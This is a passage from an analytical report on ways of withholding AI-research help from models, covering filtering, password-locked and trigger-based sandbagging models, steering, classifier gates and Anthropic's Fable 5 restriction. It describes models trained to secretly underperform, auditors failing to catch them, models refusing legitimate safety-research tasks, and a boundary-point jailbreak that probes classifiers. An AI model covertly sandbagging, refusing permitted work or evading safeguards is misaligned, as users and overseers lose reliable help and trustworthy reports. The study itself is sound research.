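A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, an unlearning-like method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics, prevented this, but no defence they tried worked against fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same weakness.

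In biology, this may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the dangerous text with a search tool, a person could use the same tool and read the text directly, so the model adds little. That argument fails for AI research, because a frontier developer's staff have already read the papers and want the model to write the training code, run the experiment and find out why it failed.

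A model that is a strong general programmer might be able to do that work from papers in its prompt. AI papers are mostly public and describe their methods in equations and pseudocode, often with a link to the code. Software engineers regularly learn to train models from such material. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a filtered subject from a few examples in the prompt. In a question on the forum LessWrong, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a reader raises the further possibility that models which keep learning could work out the missing knowledge for themselves.

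The evidence for a quick recovery is weaker than it looks, though. O'Brien and colleagues designed their questions to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, and finding an answer in a paragraph is much easier than doing research. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models would repeat medical words from a prompt but almost always misused them. A model that had never read anything about neural networks might understand just as little of a paper on a new optimizer. However, Rathi and Radford's models were tiny by frontier standards, and a larger one could probably work out more of what it read.

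The breadth of the filter therefore matters a great deal. To understand a paper on large-scale training, a model needs linear algebra, statistics, Python and the basics of neural networks. A filter narrow enough to leave the hospital unaffected keeps all of these, so the model can still read the paper and use it. A filter that prevented this would have to remove basics that the hospital needs. There may be a useful range in between, where having the model read up on each task takes the user enough time and money to matter, but I expect that range to be narrow for a model that is otherwise an excellent programmer.

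A developer could test this by training two models that are equally good at ordinary programming, one of them without documents on AI research. The developer would then give both models the same papers and library manuals and have them repair and improve the same training runs. Any remaining gap in performance would show how much help filtering withholds from a user who supplies those documents. Both models would have to be capable of this work, and even the largest GRAM model, with 5 billion weights and about 100 billion training tokens, is far too weak. Only a company that can afford to train two strong models could run the test.

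The most practical use of GRAM in AI research may be protecting a developer's internal codebase, since users can't supply unpublished knowledge themselves. The Lisp module stood in for such a codebase. A developer could train a model on its own unpublished training code, confine what the model learns from it to a module, and switch that module on only for its staff. Rivals would get no help from the developer's secret methods, but they could still use the model for everything in the open literature.

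## Fine-tuning and steering experiments: making a model refuse or do worse on chosen tasks

Making a model refuse AI research tasks or do worse on them takes much less computing power than training a new model without knowledge of AI research. The ability stays in the weights, so a little further training on good answers can usually restore it. But most customers can't retrain the model they use, so for them it matters more whether the change affects only the tasks the developer chose.

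### How a developer withholds an ability

In refusal training, the developer collects requests the model should refuse, writes a refusal for each and fine-tunes the model on these pairs. The developer also includes ordinary requests with helpful answers, like the retain set in unlearning, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The model then refuses or answers a new request depending on which kind it more closely resembles.

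The same procedure works with weak answers in place of refusals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to get them. The developer can tell a capable model to make beginner's mistakes, then delete that instruction from the training examples. Or the developer can collect answers from a smaller model, whose mistakes are genuine. Researchers often train the model to answer well only when the prompt contains a password. Ryan Greenblatt and others built such password-locked models in 2024 because the password lets researchers check that the model still has the ability.

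The developer doesn't have to change the main weights. A low-rank adapter is a small add-on to a weight matrix W. If x is the input, the output becomes

Wx + s × BAx,

where A and B are two thin matrices and s is 1 when the adapter is on and 0 when it is off. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. An adapter of rank 64, the size Taylor and colleagues used for one of their models, adds about 1 million. Switching it off restores the original model exactly, and they did this during training whenever they needed the original model's predictions.

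A steering vector changes the activations instead. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the change at one layer as

h′ = h + α × n × v,

where h is the original activation, v is a direction of length 1, n adjusts for the scale of activations at that layer and α sets the strength. To find v, they average the activations for prompts that express a behaviour, average those for prompts that suppress it, and subtract. To weaken help with AI research, a developer could use the difference between careless and careful answers.

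A provider could switch on an adapter or a steering vector only for requests that a gate flags. All other requests would get the unmodified model, so any harm would affect only flagged requests, including those flagged by mistake. A permanent change, which is what refusal training usually makes, can affect any request. No published experiment appears to have tested the gated arrangement on AI research.

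### Models that write bad code on cue

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, to write bad code in response to a line that imports Inspect, a model-testing package from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They first had a much larger model solve Python problems from the benchmark BigCodeBench, with instructions to underperform if it thought a safety team was testing it. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the results, leaving out those instructions.

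The model passed about 65% of the tests without that line, as it had before, but only about 20% with it. The bad programs ran without errors but had mistakes in their logic. The model's MMLU score did not change. Its score on school mathematics fell, probably because it had copied a different style of reasoning from the larger model.

So fine-tuning can sharply reduce coding performance in one situation and preserve it in another. But the model only had to detect the imported package. Real requests contain no such label, so the model would have to distinguish AI research from other programming, which this experiment didn't test.

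In another experiment, Jang and colleagues used the task itself as the cue, rewarding the same model for well-formatted but poor answers on KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for chip-level routines of the kind AI developers use. This setup is closer to the proposed restriction, but they used it to study whether the model could resist further training, not to compare its performance on chip-level routines and ordinary programs.

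Taylor and colleagues made several weakened versions of the open model Llama-3.3-70B and tested more of the abilities that these versions were meant to keep. One version, Tarun, was meant to fail at writing Python functions. Another, Oak, was meant to fail at capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text.

| Model | Test | Original | Weakened | With password |
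|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarun | Python functions (BigCodeBench) | 50% | 41% | 54% |
| Tarun | Data-science code (DS-1000) | 22% | 20% | 16% |
| Tarun | Capture-the-flag | 55% | 53% | 50% |
| Tarun | School mathematics | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Tarun | MMLU | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Oak | Capture-the-flag | 56% | 28% | 41% |
| Oak | Python functions (BigCodeBench) | 48% | 53% | not tested |
| Oak | Reasoning puzzles | 88% | 80% | not tested |

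The original model's BigCodeBench score differed by two points between the two rounds of testing, so small gaps in the table mean little.

Tarun became worse at one kind of Python problem but hardly changed on another, which looks like the separation within programming that a restriction needs. But many of its training examples came from BigCodeBench's own training problems, so it may have learned to fail on problems with that layout. Taylor and colleagues later found that a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling Tarun to be "helpful, harmless and honest" could reliably restore its performance, so a customer might lift such a restriction by accident.

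Oak kept its ability to write Python functions. But even with the password, it solved only 41% of the capture-the-flag exercises, compared with 56% for the original model. The training seems to have damaged some of the skill it was meant only to hide. Oak also got worse at reasoning puzzles, though this may be partly because the researchers had also trained it to overuse double negatives.

### Side effects of steering

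Steering vectors often change much more than the chosen behaviour. Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours, such as brevity, thoroughness and refusal, in three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They steered one behaviour at a time and had another language model score all 67 from 1 to 4. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

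Most of the variation was in whether answers became more elaborate or more terse. A developer who steered a model towards careless research code might therefore also get shorter explanations and fewer suggestions.

These side effects are hard to predict from how similar the behaviours' vectors are, as similarity explained at most 19% of the variation. The effect of one behaviour on another also often differed from the reverse effect. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A better method, which estimates how a change passes through later layers, correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of cases.

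Some side effects are improvements. *SteeringSafety* (2025) counted 990 measurements of behaviours the researchers had not tried to change. Of these, 515 got worse, 343 got better and 132 stayed the same. The harmful changes tended to be larger and accounted for 84% of the sum of squared changes.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including ordinary fine-tuning and written instructions, on two small Gemma models. They measured how strongly each method brought out a chosen concept and how it affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the steering. Any steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written instruction also caused more damage overall. With prompts in other languages, the intended effect often survived, but the side effects tended to get worse.

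A developer can try to limit the damage by steering only when the activations cross a boundary. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested one such method on Llama-3.3-70B. The model kept most of its general ability when it was steered towards compassion, but its MMLU score fell by 16 points when it was steered towards honesty, because the activations for ordinary text also crossed the boundary.

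No boundary in the model's activations could separate the four customers with the stalled training job, because their identical requests produce identical activations. A boundary might still pick out clearer cases of AI research, such as plans for very large pretraining runs.

Neither Ong et al. nor Yang et al. ran programs written by their steered models, so their results don't show how much steering would reduce coding ability. Before using steering, a developer would need to run the same large coding tests that unlearning requires.

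### Refusing too much

A more familiar side effect of refusal training is that the model also refuses harmless requests. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) measured this over-refusal in several open models and found that it can depend heavily on the training method. Ordinary refusal training left Llama-3-8B refusing 39.5% of harmless test requests and Llama-2-7B refusing 51.0%. With circuit breaking, the rates were 16.5% and 17.0%. The difference was smaller for a Mistral model, which refused 33.0% with ordinary refusal training and 27.0% with circuit breaking.

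These rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because tests of over-refusal usually consist of harmless requests that look dangerous. Newer models also do better. Anthropic's System Card for Fable 5 reports very low over-refusal on its standard tests of harmless requests about sensitive topics. But developers have worked on those topics for years, and one that added AI research as a new category would have to find and correct new mistakes.

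A developer could instead list what the model may do and have it refuse everything else. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues recommend this for businesses that use a general model for one purpose. They describe a car dealership whose customer-service chatbot wrote Python for members of the public. They also summarise a 2024 comparison by Yunis and others of ways to keep a model within a permitted domain. Circuit breaking combined with fine-tuning was better than fine-tuning alone at resisting hostile prompts and at rejecting unfamiliar requests outside the domain. Probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, were also good at rejecting such requests but tended to refuse legitimate ones more often.

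This approach suits a hospital that wants a model only to summarise discharge notes. It is much less useful for a general coding assistant, because the list of permitted tasks would include most of what a frontier developer's engineers need.

### Refusals of safety research

Models sometimes refuse to help with safety research even when nobody has trained them to avoid AI research. Safety researchers often ask for examples of deception, attacks or other bad behaviour, which models learn to avoid for other reasons.

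The 2025 post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small test, run three times, in which four models received 100 harmful queries with their contexts and had to write safe paraphrases of similar length and technical level. When the prompt included the phrase "for AI safety research", Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse, but some of its answers were degraded or incomplete, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task. The requested output was harmless but the input was not, so the models may have taken the phrase as a pretext for a harmful request. The test also covered only one task, and companies have since replaced the models.

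Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested models in a more realistic setting by simulating a coding assistant working inside Anthropic. They gave it research tasks such as generating training data and summarising experiments. Some tasks had general aims, such as improving a model's mathematics, while others had safety aims, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report its users to the authorities without good reason.

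Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused the safety tasks much more often than the general ones. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused far less. The two models that refused most gave several reasons: some of the aims were objectionable, they shouldn't help train themselves, or people should make the changes that would affect models in use. The overall refusal rate was about the same when the tasks involved training a different model.

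The researchers chose safety aims that they expected to provoke unusual behaviour, so these rates don't represent safety research in general. But models also refused to help with the researchers' own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format text describing the test scenarios because the research involved deception. In another project, it agreed to edit transcripts only after a researcher wrote a document explaining why the work mattered. The pre-release version of Opus 4.5 refused even with that document.

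Supporters of a restriction would want roughly the opposite pattern, with more help for safety research than for making models more capable. Training a model to refuse AI research could make the problem worse, because a safety group's requests would include both code for training a model and descriptions of bad behaviour, and either could trigger a refusal.

There is also evidence that newer models refuse safety work less often. In the June 2026 System Card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports a test in which models receive a single request for coding help with a clear use in AI safety. Claude Mythos 5 refused least often and Fable 5 slightly more often, but both refused less than every older model tested. Those requests were simpler than the long simulated projects from Souly and colleagues, so a model could do well on them and still refuse during a real project. The test also measures only refusals,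 so a model that never refused but gave safety researchers deliberately weak code would get a perfect score.

### Why a hidden weak answer costs more than a refusal

If the model refuses to repair the stalled training job, the hospital knows within seconds that it needs another model or an engineer, whereas after a plausible but wrong repair it may spend days looking for a fault in its data or machines. Fortune reported that when Anthropic briefly weakened Fable 5 without telling users, critics felt this broke a basic expectation that a tool either does what the user asks or openly refuses.

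A single failure gives the user little evidence of deliberate weakening. Suppose a full model solves 65% of a user's problems and a weakened one solves 20%, as in the experiment by Jang and colleagues, and the user thinks there is a 1% chance that the provider has weakened the model. The weakened model is about 2.3 times as likely to give a wrong answer (0.80 / 0.35), so one failure raises the user's estimate only to about 2.3%. It would take six failures in a row to raise it above 50%, or 19 with the smaller gap between Tarun's scores of 54% and 41%. Most users would blame the difficulty of the problem long before then.

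Even experts can have trouble identifying models trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues gave a team of auditors five models, two of them trained this way. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly. They were confident that only Cedar was fit for release, but the researchers had trained Cedar to imitate a much smaller model.

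How a developer produces the weak answers affects how easily they can be detected. The auditors caught Tarun in an earlier round because it made errors that looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. Jang and colleagues also found that another language model could distinguish their weakened model from honest but less capable ones by reading its code and short explanations. Cedar was harder to catch because it had learned genuine mistakes.

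Psychologists use a multiple-choice test to check patients who may be faking memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should score at about chance level, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, which makes the test much less useful. It would be even harder to apply to programming, since there is no obvious chance level for writing a program.

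Hidden weakening also makes benchmark results hard to interpret. If a model scores badly on a test of AI research, it could lack the ability or have a hidden restriction. If it scores well, the test may not have triggered the restriction, and the model could do much worse on a customer's real work. This would affect evaluators such as METR, as well as companies that use benchmarks to choose which model to buy.

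Hidden errors are also hard to notice because experiments often fail for legitimate reasons. Suppose the safety group tests a new way to detect deception, and the model writes an analysis program that leaves out the last batch of data. The method appears not to work, so the group abandons it because of a false result. A refusal would have delayed the experiment without misleading the group.

The research organisation Forethought argues in *Notes on Inference Integrity* that companies should take promises about how they run a model as seriously as their published descriptions of its intended behaviour. Anthropic publishes such a description in Claude's constitution, which asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is failing to. A hidden steering vector can break that commitment even if the model's training followed it perfectly.

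Hiding the restriction does help the developer, because a determined user can learn from a visible refusal which wording to change. But a company that hopes to build the world's best model could check for weakening by sending 20 research problems with known solutions. At the rates in the experiment by Jang and colleagues, the full model would solve about 13 and the weakened one about four. With a gap as small as Tarun's, a reliable check would take more than 100 problems, which a large developer could still afford. A restriction that weak would also withhold less help. Customers with no reason to suspect a restriction would be much less likely to run such a test.

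## Classifier tests: what screening requests catches and what it blocks by mistake

When a gate makes a mistake, either a legitimate customer gets a refusal or a weaker model, or a restricted request gets full help.

In describing Fable 5's gate for frontier AI development, Anthropic gives examples of what it targets, such as pretraining pipelines and AI chip design, but no detection or false positive rates. We found no published test of any classifier for AI research requests. The best evidence on gates concerns weapons, where Anthropic has published detailed results since 2025.

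### How developers build a gate

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a constitution, a written list of what the classifier should block and allow. The chemical-weapons version forbids help with acquiring, producing or spreading the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It allows many other topics, such as school laboratory procedures and the chemistry of cooking. Under this constitution, the classifier should also ignore harmful requests on other subjects, such as counterfeiting money, so that it learns to detect only requests related to chemical weapons.

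A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for each entry on both lists. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards. They then fine-tune a language model as a classifier to tell the forbidden examples from the allowed ones. Adding examples generated from the allowed list improved detection by over 40%, probably because they helped the classifier distinguish the two kinds more accurately.

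A constitution for AI research could forbid planning a pretraining run on thousands of processors and allow adapting a small model to summarise hospital discharge notes. The developer could change these rules later by editing the constitution, generating new examples and retraining the classifier. Anthropic did this for biology in August 2026, after asking experts inside and outside the company which harmless uses to add.

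The first system ran one classifier on every request and another on every answer, which was expensive. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, do most of the screening with a probe on the model's own activations. Their system works as follows:

1. At each token, the probe computes σ(w · a + b), where a is a long list of activations from all the model's layers, w and b come from training, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The system averages over nearby tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.
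2. If the score stays below a threshold, the model answers normally. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the next step.
3. A separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the request and the answer together.
4. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's raw score to 0.45 times the classifier's, and blocks the exchange if the total is too high.

The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or over 20,000 times as many.

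### What the weapons gates caught

Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons gate on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training. The gated model blocked over 95% of them, while the same model without the gate blocked 14%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the gate raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An earlier prototype held up well against more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

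Cunningham and colleagues compared four classifier designs for screening requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
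|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last design clearly costs less to run than the earlier ones. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, so cost is no obstacle to adding a gate for AI research. It is less certain that the last design is more secure, because its breach rate is based on a single breach in about 198,000 attempts.

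Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That figure overstates the improvement. In the comparison of the four designs, the version with separate classifiers refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the reduction was about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% counts every refused query, including any that deserved refusal, so the share of ordinary traffic refused by mistake could be lower.

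### Why machine learning is harder to recognise

The first gate made far more mistakes on chemistry than on other subjects, even though Schedule 1 is a short list of named chemicals that few people have any reason to make. Sharma and colleagues found that it blocked an extra 3.4% of users' chemistry conversations, about nine times the increase in general traffic. It flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the mistakes fell mostly on experts. A similar gate on AI research would probably block the physicists training a network to imitate turbulent flow more often than a student following a tutorial.

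Sharma and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of them. But a larger classifier can't tell customers apart when they send the same request, as the four customers with the stalled training job do. If one in 500 people who sent such a request worked for a frontier developer, flagging every sender would be correct 0.2% of the time.

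Cybersecurity is a closer comparison than chemistry because security work and ordinary programming share most of their vocabulary. Anthropic's September 2026 System Card for Fable 5.1 describes a gate with the same two stages, a probe followed by a classifier. Anthropic weighted long agentic tasks more heavily in training because they make large-scale misuse possible. The gate lets users search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, since attackers are less likely to have the source. A gate can apply this rule because the request includes either source code or a compiled program. For AI research, a gate might similarly use the number of processors in a configuration file, but only when the user includes the file.

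Anthropic tested the cybersecurity gate on purely defensive sessions, such as fixing a known flaw. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5. A language model decided which sessions were purely defensive, so the test partly measures how often two AI systems agree. The definition of AI research is even less settled, so agreement between two models would be even weaker evidence that the flags were right.

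### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose that 100 of every million requests are frontier AI research, that the gate catches 95% of them, and that its false positive rate is 0.1%. All three figures are assumptions. The gate then flags 95 requests correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so its precision is

95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

Better detection would hardly improve precision. Catching all 100 restricted requests would still leave it at about 9%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 16%. Precision depends just as much on how many requests are restricted, which is hard to know. If 1,000 in every million were restricted instead of 100, precision would be 49%.

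If flags were limited to Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic, a gate could flag at most 300 requests in a million. To catch the same 95 restricted requests, it could wrongly flag only about 205 others, which means a false positive rate of about 0.02% and precision of about 32%. That is a demanding target, because the final weapons gate refused 0.05% of traffic in total, on a subject that is easier to recognise.

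Whether ten mistaken refusals for every correct one are acceptable depends on what the correct one prevents. One detailed answer about weapons might contribute to many deaths, so a developer can justify many mistaken refusals. Answering one AI research request is more likely to save an engineer an hour. Ten mistaken refusals could easily delay other customers more than one correct refusal delays a frontier company.

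### Who gets the wrong flags

Even a false-positive rate of 0.02% understates the problem, because the mistakes will fall mostly on requests that resemble AI research. If machine-learning work makes up 2% of traffic, or 20,000 requests in a million, and all of the roughly 200 mistakes fall on it, the classifier wrongly flags 1% of machine-learning requests, 50 times the average rate.

Coding agents raise the stakes because one may send 200 requests in a session as it reads files, edits them and runs tests. If each request has an independent 1% chance of a wrong flag, the chance of at least one interruption is

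1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The result depends heavily on how concentrated the mistakes are. The middle row below uses the ninefold difference between chemistry and general traffic from the first weapons gate. The other inputs are assumptions.

| Where about 200 mistakes per million fall | Machine-learning requests wrongly flagged | 200-request sessions interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all traffic | 0.02% | 4% |
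| Nine times as often on machine-learning work | 0.18% | 30% |
| Entirely on machine-learning work | 1% | 87% |

Assuming that wrong flags are independent probably overstates the number of sessions affected. Requests in one session share much of the same code and conversation, so a gate that wrongly flags one will probably flag others. In the most clustered case, it would flag every request in 1% of the sessions and none in the rest. Most customers would then notice nothing, but a hospital whose code looked like pretraining code would hardly be able to use the model.

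In a small outside test in June 2026, Fable 5's gates blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, according to the website seconds0. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often any particular customer will be blocked. Because Anthropic had deliberately made the biology gate very broad at that point, the test is weak evidence of how accurate a gate can be.

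To interrupt no more than 5% of 200-request sessions, the gate could wrongly flag only about 0.026% of machine-learning requests, still assuming that mistakes are independent. That is about five mistakes per million requests of all kinds.

### Moving the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses how high the score must be before the system blocks a request. Raising this threshold blocks fewer acceptable requests by mistake but lets more restricted ones through. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of longer conversations.

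Suppose the scores of ordinary and restricted requests follow two bell curves of equal width. If the centres are 4.7 standard deviations apart, the gate catches 95% of restricted requests at a false positive rate of 0.1%, as in the earlier calculation. The centres might be only 3 standard deviations apart if the two kinds of request are more alike.

| False positive rate | Mistakes per million requests | Detection, centres 4.7 apart | Detection, centres 3 apart |
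|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 99% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95% | 46% |
| 0.02% | 200 | 88% | 29% |

A developer that reached 0.02% by raising the threshold alone would catch 88% of restricted requests instead of 95%. With more overlap, it would catch only about three in ten. These curves are illustrative, and nobody has published the real ones for AI research.

Anthropic has mostly chosen to accept more mistaken blocks in exchange for better security. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic trained a new one that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine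 coding and debugging, even though its target was a narrow set of cyberattack skills.

A better classifier or a narrower rule can reduce mistakes without giving up as much coverage. The biology update used both. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so part of the 85% fall in fallbacks came from allowing queries it had originally meant to block. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. Anthropic also put coverage before precision when it launched the gate for AI research, so some of that gate's early mistakes may be equally easy to fix. The rest would be harder, because an exemption for ordinary model training would also cover much of what a frontier company's engineers do.

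### What a fallback changes

If a gate wrongly flags the hospital's request about its stalled job and sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, the hospital will probably still get a correct fix. Interconnects quotes Anthropic as calling this fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal", which seems right for a short coding question. Users lose more on long projects such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where Opus 4.8 made much slower progress than Fable 5.

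Some users also need to know which model did the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer itself. People testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which tasks the older model had answered. The safety group would have the same problem if it compared the behavior of two models.

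It is tempting to conclude that a fallback justifies a broader gate, since each mistake costs less. But a correct flag also achieves less, because the frontier company gets help from Opus 4.8 too. Let p be the chance that a request is restricted, H the harm that a flag prevents if it is, and C the cost of the flag if it isn't. Flagging is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

If the harm prevented by flagging a restricted request (H) is ten times the loss from flagging a permitted one by mistake (C), the developer should flag any request with more than about a 9% chance of being restricted. Suppose a fallback cuts C to a tenth of its former value but H only to half. The cut-off then drops to about 2%, so the developer should flag more requests. If the fallback reduces both by the same proportion, the cut-off doesn't change. On everyday coding tasks, falling back to Opus 4.8 may reduce H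 and C by about the same proportion.

### What a test for AI research would need

To test such a gate, a developer would need a large collection of legitimate machine-learning requests. If the gate made no mistakes on n of them, the developer could be 95% confident that its false positive rate was below about 3/n. Showing that the rate on machine-learning work is below 0.02% would therefore take 15,000 requests with no mistakes, three times the number of conversations Sharma and colleagues used to measure added refusals. For cases like the stalled job, the people labelling the requests would also have to know who sent them.

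Detection is harder to measure than precision. A developer can estimate precision by reading flagged requests, but those don't show how many restricted requests the gate missed. If only 100 in a million requests are restricted, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen ones to find one. The developer would probably test the gate on invented examples instead, which may be clearer than real ones. On the other hand, the weapons gates faced people who were trying to evade them, while many engineers at frontier companies would at first ask openly. Detection might look excellent in the first weeks, then fall as those engineers learned to reword their requests or split them into ordinary-looking pieces.

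## Deployed systems: the limits on Claude Fable since June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden limit on help with frontier AI research. By Thursday it had replaced the limit with a visible gate. This episode is the best available evidence on how such a restriction works with real customers, though many of the figures come from Anthropic.

### From a hidden limit to a visible gate

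In its launch post, Anthropic listed three subjects that Fable 5's classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers or reasoning. The company promised to tell users about every fallback. A fourth subject, "frontier LLM development", appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page System Card. Fable 5 would still answer requests about it, but Anthropic would weaken the answers without telling the user. According to the passage that Ready publicised, the methods were changes to the prompt, steering vectors and small trained additions to the weights.

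On launch day, Anthropic forecast that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It did not define "traffic". If these organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would affect roughly 30% or more of it. The share would be smaller if they sent far more than average, which seems likely for AI developers, whose coding agents run all day.

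The reaction was so hostile that Anthropic changed the policy late on Wednesday evening, Understanding AI reported. Flagged requests would now fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did for biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which, by Anthropic's account, would have let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now called the choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

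*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the probing with an attack called boundary-point jailbreaking, which the UK's AI Security Institute had published. The attacker sends many prompts, notes which ones the classifier flags, and uses each result to revise the wording towards one that passes. A slightly worse answer gives no such clear signal, because the attacker would have to test the code each time to judge its quality. A developer that reveals when a prompt has been flagged can compensate by broadening the classifier so that near misses trigger it too, but this also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic told Fortune at the time that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

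The post also raises the question of why Anthropic hid this safeguard but not the cybersecurity one, where the stakes seem higher. The company's explanation doesn't answer this, because a hidden cybersecurity safeguard could presumably also have been narrower and quicker to release.

### How the category changed

Anthropic has described the restricted category in several documents. The later wording comes from two of its support pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

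| Date | Document | Examples of restricted work | Result of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | First System Card for Fable 5 | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, design of machine-learning chips | Weaker answer, no notice |
| 11 June 2026 | Revised System Card for Fable 5 | The same three | Fallback to Opus 4.8, with a notice |
| September 2026 or later | Support page for Fable 5 and 5.1 | Distributed training infrastructure, design of machine-learning chips, kernels for certain non-standard chips | Fallback to an Opus model, with a notice |
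| September 2026 or later | Support page for Opus 5 and 5.5 | Kernels for certain machine-learning chips | Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5, with a notice |

After June, the list of examples included kernels (chip-level routines) and no longer included pretraining pipelines. Because these are only examples, a request about a pretraining pipeline may still trigger the gate. Kernels for unusual chips are easier for a classifier to detect because the code usually shows which chip it is for, whereas a few lines from a pretraining pipeline can look just like the hospital's fine-tuning script.

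Anthropic does not say which chips count as non-standard. If the term excludes Nvidia's common processors, the restriction would hardly affect most people who write GPU code. It could still affect a start-up that has designed a cheaper chip and wants existing models to run on it, even if the start-up never trains a model. "Distributed training infrastructure", read literally, still covers the stalled job on four processors.

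According to the support pages, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, as well as the user's latest message. This makes the gate more likely to detect the configuration of a very large training run. It also means that ordinary programmers could trigger the gate, for example at a hospital that keeps a paper on large-scale pretraining in the same folder as its own code.

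After a fallback, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the gate again. One mistaken flag early in a long coding session can therefore affect many later answers. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

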